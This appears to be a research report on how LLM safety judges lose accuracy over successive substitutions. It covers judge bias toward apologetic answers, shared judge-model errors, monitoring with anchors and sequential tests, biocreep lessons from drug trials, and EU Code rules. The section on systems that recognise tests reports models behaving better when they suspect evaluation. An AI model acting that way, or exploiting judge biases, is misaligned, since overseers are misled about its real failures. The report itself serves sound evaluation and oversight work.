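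Suppose a judge had 90% sensitivity in its validation study and raises no false alarms. The current AI system produces 200 failures in 10,000 outputs. The judge catches 180, so the developer reports a failure rate of 1.8%. The next system also produces 200 failures, but the judge catches only 75% of them, or 150, so the reported rate falls by a sixth to 1.5% although the new system is no safer. If the new system produced 240 failures, 20% more than the old one, the judge would catch 180 and the reported rate would still be 1.8%.

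More data would make the false improvement more convincing. The drop would not be statistically significant with 10,000 outputs from each system (p ≈ 0.10), but it would be with 20,000 from each (p ≈ 0.02). If the developer corrects for the judge's known errors using the old sensitivity, the false improvement remains, with corrected rates of 2% and about 1.7%.

The share of failures a judge catches can fall even if the judge doesn't change. Suppose it catches 95% of blatant failures and 55% of subtle ones. If 175 of the old system's 200 failures are blatant, the judge catches 90% of all 200. If the new system refuses more of the blatant requests but makes more subtle mistakes, so that half its failures are subtle, the same judge catches 75%.

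### A new model's style

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested how much superficial features of an answer affect safety judges. They used 11 judge models from five families and 576 prompts on subjects such as misinformation and self-harm. They altered the answers in ways that should not affect safety: opening with an apology, citing a fake authority, closing with an offer of more help, or saying the same thing in more words. They also swapped the order in which the judge saw two answers.

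In one test, each judge compared an answer with a copy that began with an apology, and should have declared a tie. GPT-4 Turbo called the apologetic copy safer almost every time. Nine of the 11 judges favoured the copy by at least 39 percentage points, while one, Command R, favoured the original by 49. The effect was smaller when judges compared answers from two different models, but adding an apology still moved a model's win rate by up to 15 points. Changing the order of the answers moved it by up to 29.

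Models often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so a judge can learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety. Such a judge could reach a high agreement rate with people in a validation study on a system that apologises only when it refuses, then pass harmful answers from a system that apologises and complies anyway. The judges agreed with people on 62% to 71% of comparisons, and those that agreed more were not consistently harder to mislead. A panel of three judges with opposing biases did better than most single judges, but apologies and the order of the answers still affected its judgments.

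These judges are now old, and they chose the safer of two answers instead of passing or failing a single answer, so the size of the effects may be quite different today. A developer can easily repeat the test on a current judge by adding an apology to each planted failure and counting how many verdicts change.

### Mistakes that the judge and the model share

A model sometimes gives a harmful answer because it doesn't recognise a danger, and a judge with the same gap in its knowledge will pass that answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on a safety dataset had an average correlation of 0.60, where unrelated errors would give 0. On a general benchmark, these three judges were over 90% accurate, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. On that benchmark, the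 average error correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight model was only 0.07. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors across two kinds of judge, and moving to each vendor's higher tier did not remove them.

These experiments compared judges with each other, not with the models they grade. But if a model makes similar mistakes as a writer and as a judge, a judge validated on weaker systems will do worse on a system about as capable as itself. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence, though it concerns models' traits rather than safety. Model judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match that model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same samples did not.

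A judge may also favour models related to it. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimated that a GPT-4 judge preferred models from its own provider on MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark. The estimate was 0.411, which on the usual log-odds scale would turn an even contest into about 60 to 40. However, *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found that two of its six judges gave lower scores to answers from models that generate text the same way they do. A developer therefore can't assume the direction of the bias, and needs to measure it again when the judge or the evaluated system comes from a new model family.

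### Systems that recognise tests

In 96% of episodes in one pre-deployment test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on the institute's December study. Validation on earlier models relies on failures those models produced in tests. If a newer model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, its worst failures will appear only in ordinary use, and the validation study will not have measured how well the judge detects them.

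A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits, in which a judge looked for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a model's choices. The judge found them in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

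Test recognition could also affect a cheap protocol more than an expensive one, because a fixed set of automated prompts may look more like a test than a conversation with a skilled red-teamer does. If so, the gap between the two protocols' results would grow as models get better at recognising tests. A study in which both protocols grade the same stored answers can't detect this, because it compares only the grading.

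### Changes to the judge and to the experts' standards

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma judge was stricter on specially constructed cases, but on ordinary proposals the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of proposals the same score, though it still wrote a specific critique of each one. On code reviews, the same version could still tell good work from bad, so checking a judge in one subject doesn't show how it performs in another.

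Upgrading a judge may not make it more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) made 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions or sizes of judge on several datasets, and found a reliable gain in accuracy in only two. Changing the judge's instructions can matter as much as changing the model. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a stricter prompt lowered a judge's average scores by up to 0.15 for chatbot answers and up to 0.23 for summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. None of these studies used safety verdicts, so a safety team can't tell from them how large a change to expect.

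The experts' standards can change too. Chemists might start to treat a partial recipe as harmful once other tools can easily fill in the missing steps. An unchanged judge would then miss more of what the experts flag. Rewriting its instructions may not be enough, because Alloula and colleagues found that safety judges mostly kept applying their default safety standards when told to apply a different policy.

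### Checking the judge between comparisons

A developer can freeze the judge's version, prompt and settings if the provider allows it. Yang and colleagues also recommend recording how often the software fails to extract a verdict from the judge's reply and what it does when that happens, since a default verdict can look like a change of judgement. Providers may still retire old versions, and even an unchanged judge can give different verdicts on the same input. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its choices when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reran it at the setting meant to remove randomness.

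A retained set of planted failures shows whether the judge has changed. Li uses such a set of fixed answers with fixed human labels, which he calls anchors. A new AI system can't affect these answers, so if the judge's scores on them change, the judge must have changed. But in the opening example only the system had changed, so the judge would still catch 90% of the retained failures, and the developer also needs fresh failures from the new system.

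With 50 fresh failures, the developer could raise an alarm if the judge misses ten or more. This rule has an 84% chance of detecting a fall to 75% sensitivity, and a 2.5% chance of a false alarm if sensitivity is still 90%. People, not the judge, must identify these failures. AISI used examples that people had identified to test a model that monitors for cheating, and still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Another model is a poor substitute for people. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns of "meta-evaluation drift", in which models that check other models become consistent with one another while moving away from human judgement.

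Experts should also review a small random share of ordinary outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. If 2% of outputs are failures and experts read 20 outputs a week, they will see about 21 failures a year, which is too few to track sensitivity closely. The review may still reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to plant. Mixing in some old cases would show whether the experts still label them the same way.

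Frequent checks create many chances for a false alarm. Li repeated a standard test at the 5% level after every new observation, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. A sequential test limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often the developer checks.

Li's method works like a series of bets against the claim that the judge is unchanged. A simple version for the opening example starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 2.5 after each miss and by 5/6 after each catch. (These are the ratios of the probabilities under a 25% and a 10% miss rate: 0.25/0.10 and 0.75/0.90.) If the judge still misses 10% of failures, the average multiplier is

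0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 5/6 = 1,

so the score does not grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the judge now misses 25%, the score reaches 20 after about 37 failures on average. Four misses at the very start would be enough.

In Li's experiments, the judge re-scored one of 200 anchors after every five new items. The method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries, typically after about 500 items. When the judge stayed the same, it raised false alarms in two of 60 runs. With 50 anchors re-scored a quarter as often, it detected the switch in only four of 60 runs. A monitoring scheme can therefore be statistically valid but too small to detect a real change. Li adds that the anchors need refreshing if the standard behind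 the human labels changes.

### When to run a new comparison, and what it costs

The developer should write down in advance which events call for a check and which results call for a new comparison with the experts. For example:

| What has changed | First check | Run a new comparison if |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's version, prompt or threshold | Re-score the retained cases | Sensitivity falls, or verdicts change on severe failures |
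| The evaluated system | Grade 50 fresh failures from it | The judge misses ten or more |
| The kinds of hazard or languages covered | Look for such cases in the original study | There were too few to test |
| The experts' instructions | Have experts relabel old cases | They reverse more verdicts than a limit set beforehand |

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before a new version of the judge replaces the old one. The audit shows whether the new judge is uniformly stricter or more lenient, which the developer can correct by recalibrating, or whether it ranks cases differently or no longer distinguishes between them. Passing the audit against the previous judge is not enough for long, because small losses can build up over several replacements. Having the comparison expire after a fixed period, such as one year, covers changes that nobody noticed.

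Revalidating the judge every year can cancel most of the savings. At the earlier prices, a judge saves almost $50,000 each time it replaces the chemists on 1,000 answers. Comparing the two on 420 planted failures and 420 harmless answers costs $42,000 in chemists' time. A developer who runs one 1,000-answer evaluation a year would save only about $8,000, before paying for the planted cases, and might as well keep the chemists.

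The objection is much weaker for a developer who evaluates 12 systems a year and saves nearly $600,000. One full comparison a year would cost $42,000, or 7% of the savings. A full comparison for each system would cost $504,000 and use up most of the savings, but checking 50 fresh failures from each would cost only $30,000. The yearly comparison and these checks would together cost $72,000, or 12% of the savings.

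This estimate assumes that the developer can find fresh failures cheaply. If 2% of outputs are failures, chemists would need to read about 2,500 ordinary outputs to find 50, which would cost $125,000 per system. Testers could instead provoke failures with attacks, or have the new system rewrite known harmful answers in its own style. Rewritten answers would show whether the new style misleads the judge, but not whether the system makes new kinds of mistake, so some of the 50 should come from attacks and from the experts' weekly reading.

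## How repeated substitutions erode an evaluation

Even if the developer runs a comparison every year, small losses can build up into biocreep if it tests each new judge only against the one it replaces. Suppose experts catch 90% of harmful answers and the margin is five percentage points. (These figures are invented, as are those in later examples that name no source.) Judge B catches 87% and passes against the experts. Judge C then catches 84% and passes against B. C is six points worse than the experts, which exceeds the margin, but nobody compares the two.

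The table adds two more replacements and applies each protocol to a system with 40 severe failures a year.

| Protocol | Failures caught | Loss against its predecessor | Loss against the experts | Severe failures missed in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90% | – | – | 4 |
| Judge B | 87% | 3 points | 3 points | 5.2 |
| Judge C | 84% | 3 points | 6 points | 6.4 |
| Judge D | 81% | 3 points | 9 points | 7.6 |
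| Judge E | 78% | 3 points | 12 points | 8.8 |

No replacement exceeded the margin, but judge E misses more than twice as many failures as the experts did.

### Larger studies and repeated attempts

If the two protocols in each comparison disagree on 10% of failures, a judge that is three points worse has about a one-in-four chance of passing a study of 420 failures. All four judges would pass only about 0.4% of the time. With 2,000 failures per study, each judge has an 81% chance, and all four pass about 43% of the time. With 10,000, all four would almost certainly pass. Larger studies are better at excluding judges that lose more than five points, but they also make this kind of creep more likely because they show more clearly that a three-point loss is within the margin.

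The smaller study gives much less protection if the developer tries several candidates at each step. With five independent candidates each time, each three points worse than the current judge, the chance that at least one passes is 77%, and the chance of completing all four replacements rises from 0.4% to 35%. With ten candidates, the chance of completing all four is 81%. The real chances would be somewhat lower, because candidates that grade the same failures tend to pass or fail together.

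Choosing the best-looking candidate also hides part of the loss. The best-looking of five would appear to lose about 1.2 points on average, although it truly loses three. After four replacements, the developer would have recorded a total loss of about five points when the true loss is 12. This is another reason to choose a judge on one set of cases and test it on another.

### How often creep appears in medicine

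*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) used simulations to find out when biocreep occurs. Each chain began with a trial of an effective drug against a placebo, followed by ten non-inferiority trials. To pass, a new drug had to keep at least half of the current standard's effect. In most of the simulations, the approved drug with the highest estimated effect became the standard for the next trial. The researchers ran 1,000 chains for each set of conditions and counted those in which an ineffective drug, defined as one that barely outperformed a placebo, was approved.

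| Conditions | Chains that approved an ineffective drug |
|---|---|
| Each drug works equally well in every trial | 0% to 6.0% |
| The share of patients who can benefit varies at random | 0% to 13.3% |
| That share falls steadily, from 95% to 45% | 0% to 16.3% |
| The share falls, and the analysis ignores uncertainty about the standard's effect | Up to 48% |

Creep was therefore rare while constancy held. Larger trials also helped more in that case. Recording 500 events per trial instead of 100 cut the worst rate from 6.0% to 1.0%, but only from 16.3% to 10.2% when the share of responsive patients was falling. Ineffective drugs usually appeared late in a chain. In one setting that Everson-Stewart and Emerson examined closely, the median chain that approved an ineffective drug first did so in its ninth trial.

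In that setting, chains that went wrong had often started from an exaggerated result. In their first trial, the observed event rate on placebo was about 1.9 times the rate on the drug, compared with about 1.7 in the other chains, when the true ratio was at most 1.5. An inflated estimate of the first drug's benefit makes later drugs look better too, because investigators use it to infer how much better those drugs are than placebo.

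Another simulation more closely resembles how developers replace judges. In one setting with a falling share of responsive patients, no chain approved an ineffective drug when the new drugs came from a fixed population. When the new drugs tended to be slightly weaker than the current standard, 23% of chains approved one, even with the correct analysis. A developer who repeatedly looks for a cheaper version of the current judge may well be choosing from candidates that also tend to be slightly weaker.

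Odem-Davis and Fleming (2015), in *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials*, were less reassuring. They found that the risk can be great even when constancy holds. Their stricter definition of failure included approving a drug that kept too little of the standard's effect. They had in mind antibiotics for pneumonia, where a drug can be much better than nothing and still lead to more deaths if doctors use it instead of the best one. This definition suits safety evaluation better, because the looser one might count judge E as effective even though it has lost 12 points.

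Reviews of actual trials have found little sign of a general decline. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, obtained results from 63 registered trials and found that the new treatments were on average slightly better than the old ones. They concluded that biocreep was "not imminent, at least on average".

A later study from the same group examined whether the margins would protect patients if new treatments were less promising. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment*, took the margins and sample sizes of 174 trials and simulated how often a treatment that passed would be worse than the old one. Averaged over the trials, 36% of the treatments that passed would be worse if half of all new treatments were worse, and 68% would be worse if 84% of new treatments were.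 Non-inferiority tests therefore filter out some inferior treatments, but the share of passing treatments that are worse depends heavily on how good the candidates are. Gladstone and Vach concentrated on a middle case in which 69% of new treatments are worse. In that case, the median trial had a 56% chance that a passing treatment was worse. They acknowledge that the half-and-half case may be more realistic, since two reviews had found average effects near zero.

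These reviews compared each new treatment with its immediate predecessor and did not follow a series of replacements, so their averages could hide a decline in one field. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* warns of biocreep in coronary stents and heart valves if manufacturers test each generation only against the one before. Manufacturers often test these devices against a competitor's, sometimes with margins that would allow the rate of bad outcomes to rise by more than half. The review does not show that the devices have become worse.

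AI evaluation seems more vulnerable to this erosion than medicine. Drug companies usually hope to improve on existing treatments in some respect, while a developer may choose a judge mainly because it costs less. Constancy is also less secure, since the systems under evaluation change every few months. A new judge may use a more capable model and be better than its predecessor, but only two of the 18 comparisons of neighbouring judges described earlier showed a reliable gain in accuracy. Developers therefore can't assume that upgrades will make up for the losses.

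### Chains of model judges

A chain of substitutions can form without anyone planning it. Researchers collect human labels and build a large-model judge that matches them well. They or others then train a smaller judge on the large judge's grades, or check it against those grades. The smaller judge is cheaper, but it is connected to the human labels only through the large judge.

The agreement rates at each link in a chain of substitutions give only a rough estimate of agreement between its two ends. In the scanner study described earlier, a researcher agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of a sample of responses, and a model judge agreed with GPT-5.2 on 89% of a different sample. If both figures held for the same responses, the judge could agree with the researcher on anywhere from 82% of them, if the two sets of disagreements never overlapped, to 96%, if they overlapped as much as possible.

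Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a chain of substitutions and compared both of its judges with the original human labels. StrongREJECT is a benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. Five paid labellers rated how far each response complied with a forbidden request, on a scale that the researchers rescaled to 0–1. The researchers used the median rating for each of the 1,361 responses as the human standard.

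The large judge was GPT-4o-mini with a written rubric. It recorded whether the model had refused and rated how specific and convincing the response was. A refusal scored 0, and any response that wasn't a refusal scored the average of the two ratings. Souly and colleagues then used this judge to score about 15,000 other responses, and trained Gemma 2B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, to reproduce those scores.

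| Comparison with the human labels | Rubric judge | Small judge trained on its labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on all responses | 0.077 | 0.084 |
| Average error where people saw some harm | 0.196 | 0.244 |
| Average score minus average human score | 0.012 | −0.023 |
| Correlation with the human ranking of jailbreaks | 0.846 | 0.900 |

Across all responses, the small judge's error was only 0.007 higher. On responses in which people saw some harm, it was about a quarter higher, although the uncertainty ranges for those two figures overlap slightly.

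The published averages also indicate the direction of the errors. Responses that people called harmless received average scores of 0.039 from the rubric judge and 0.035 from the small one. Together with the figures in the table, these averages imply that people saw some harm in about a quarter of the responses. On those responses, the rubric judge scored about 0.07 below the human labels on average, and the small judge about 0.2 below. The extra substitution therefore seems to have lowered the scores for harmful responses, but the overall error stayed low because most responses were harmless.

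The small judge was at least as good at ranking jailbreaks by effectiveness, which is what many users of the benchmark want to know. It would be a poorer choice for finding every harmful response. Both judges did far better than most of the older automatic methods in the study. The human standard was also limited, because it came from paid labellers instead of specialists and most of the systems that produced the responses are now very old.

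Later researchers reuse such judges. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses the StrongREJECT rubric, again with GPT-4o-mini, to grade responses from a Qwen model. The study included a check against human labels, but on a different benchmark, and the paper acknowledges that this check did not directly validate the rubric. It therefore reports the rubric's verdicts separately, as supporting evidence, and does not merge them with its main judge's verdicts into a single "ground truth". This is a sensible way to reuse a judge. Training a new judge on those verdicts would have put it another step away from human labels.

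### Comparing every judge with the experts

The most direct safeguard is to test every new judge against the experts. With 2,000 failures and 10% discordance, judge C would have less than one chance in a thousand of passing. Even a study of 420 failures would have a 91% chance of showing that judge E's loss exceeds five points, if judge E disagreed with the experts on 20% of them.

A developer can return to the original standard more easily than a drug company, which often can't use a placebo again. *A victim of its own progress* recommends that investigators testing migraine drugs base their margins partly on the older drug's original placebo-controlled trials. A developer can go further and keep the answers that the experts graded. At the earlier prices, running four judges on 420 stored answers costs only $84.

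*The DURATIONS randomised trial design* applies the same idea to finding the shortest effective course of treatment. It tests all the durations in one trial, which avoids the biocreep that could result if investigators tested a slightly shorter course, adopted it if it passed, and then tested an even shorter one against it. Likewise, a developer could have the experts and every candidate judge grade the same failures, instead of working down from the most expensive judge to the cheapest.

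A developer who has only the separate studies can estimate the total loss by adding their results, but the uncertainty grows with each study. With four studies of 420 failures each, the estimate for judge E would be 12 points, give or take 6.0. One direct comparison on 420 failures, a quarter as many, would give 12 points, give or take 4.1. In the drug simulations, ignoring the uncertainty from earlier trials produced the worst results.

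The experts should not remain the reference if something better replaces them. Suppose the experts catch 90% of failures, judge B catches 95%, and a cheaper judge catches 86%. The cheaper judge could pass against the experts because it is only four points worse, but replacing judge B with it would lose nine points. Odem-Davis and Fleming recommend using the best available treatment as the standard. A developer would therefore compare each candidate with the best protocol so far, even if a weaker one is in current use.

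All of this assumes that the original standard was sound. Axelsson points out that showing two new treatments to be equivalent adds little if neither has good evidence behind it. If a developer's first protocol was an untested judge, or used experts who copied a judge's labels, the developer has no expert standard to return to and has to create one. Mo and colleagues warn that a badly conducted trial can let an ineffective treatment become the standard, which makes every later trial easier to pass.

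### A limit on the total loss

A loss budget is the most that all substitutions together may lose relative to the original protocol. Testing each new judge against the experts, with the full budget as the margin, enforces this limit with far fewer cases than dividing the budget among the expected replacements. If a five-point budget were divided among four replacements, each judge would have to stay within 1.25 points of its predecessor. At 10% discordance, a study with that margin needs about 6,700 failures, compared with 420 for a five-point margin.

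Gladstone and Vach propose an additional margin for drug trials, which they call M3. It is narrow enough that fewer than half of the treatments that pass would be worse than the old one, even if 69% of all candidates were worse. For a treatment that succeeds 90% of the time, M3 is four or five percentage points, depending on the power of the study. A five-point margin could therefore satisfy M3 and still allow the fall from 90% to 78%. M3 limits how often a passing candidate is worse, given an assumed mix of candidates, but not the total loss over a series of substitutions.

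The budget also has to cover substitutions in other parts of the protocol. Suppose a developer replaces a human red team with automated prompts that draw out 95% as many harmful answers. It then adds a triage step that refers 95% of those answers for grading, and replaces the expert graders with a judge that catches 95% as many of the referred answers. Each change loses only 5%, but if the losses are unrelated, the new protocol finds about 86% of what the old one would have found. Comparing graders on stored answers would measure only the last loss. To measure the total, the developer occasionally has to run both protocols from start to finish on the same system.

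### Retained failures and full expert reviews

A stored set of failures makes repeated comparison with the experts affordable, but its value declines with use. If a developer adjusts every new judge's prompt until the judge does well on the same 420 answers, the judges will end up tuned to those answers. Keeping part of the set sealed until each judge's final test slows this, as does replacing some answers with new failures each year.

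Periodically returning to full expert review protects the evaluations that use it, but like the weekly expert reading described earlier, it includes too few failures to test the judge well. If 2% of a system's answers are harmful, a review of 1,000 answers includes only 20 failures. Even if someone later established which answers were harmful, the interval for judge E's loss would extend about 19 points either way, so the $50,000 review could easily miss a 12-point loss. Mixing the stored failures into the experts' workload would cost another $21,000 and make the review large enough to detect a loss of that size.

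### The EU rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has a rule for a related problem, in which a company relies on the assessment of one AI model to do less assessment of another. The document is part of a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says this part is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models.

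A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk. It then does not need to have independent outside evaluators test the new model for that risk, and it need not publish a summary of its report on a model with this status. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, includes the three conditions for the new model:

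- The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error", on light-weight benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities.
- The company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

Most of the protection against creep comes from the conditions on the reference model. It must have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report. Suppose model A has done this, and model B skips outside evaluation because it is similarly safe. On the most natural reading, B has not completed the full process, so the company has to compare model C with A or another fully assessed model. But the Code does not explicitly prohibit using B as the reference, and a company might argue that B completed every part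 of the process that applied to it, a dispute that one sentence added to the Code could settle.

The Code also limits such comparisons to a single version of each model, so a company can't treat a whole product line as the reference. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another suitable one or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. A chain of judges usually lacks this safeguard. If a developer discovers that judge B was never as good as the experts, every later judge validated only against B should lose its approval too.

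An exception weakens the rule. A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having completed the full assessment, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The exception matters less for the most capable new models, which would score too high to qualify by comparison with such an old model, but it could still help a smaller one qualify.

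The Code also gives no number for a "negligible" difference, and it allows companies to disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. These increases can't accumulate while every model is compared with A, but they can once the company adopts a new reference, because no limit applies to the total change since the first reference. A full assessment of each new reference provides some protection, but the company judges the result by acceptance criteria it sets in its own safety framework.

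The benchmark comparison can also mislead if the company graded model C with a later judge that misses more dangerous answers than the one it used for model A. The Code tells companies to allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", but a company that has kept A's answers can remove this source of error by grading both models' answers with the same judge.
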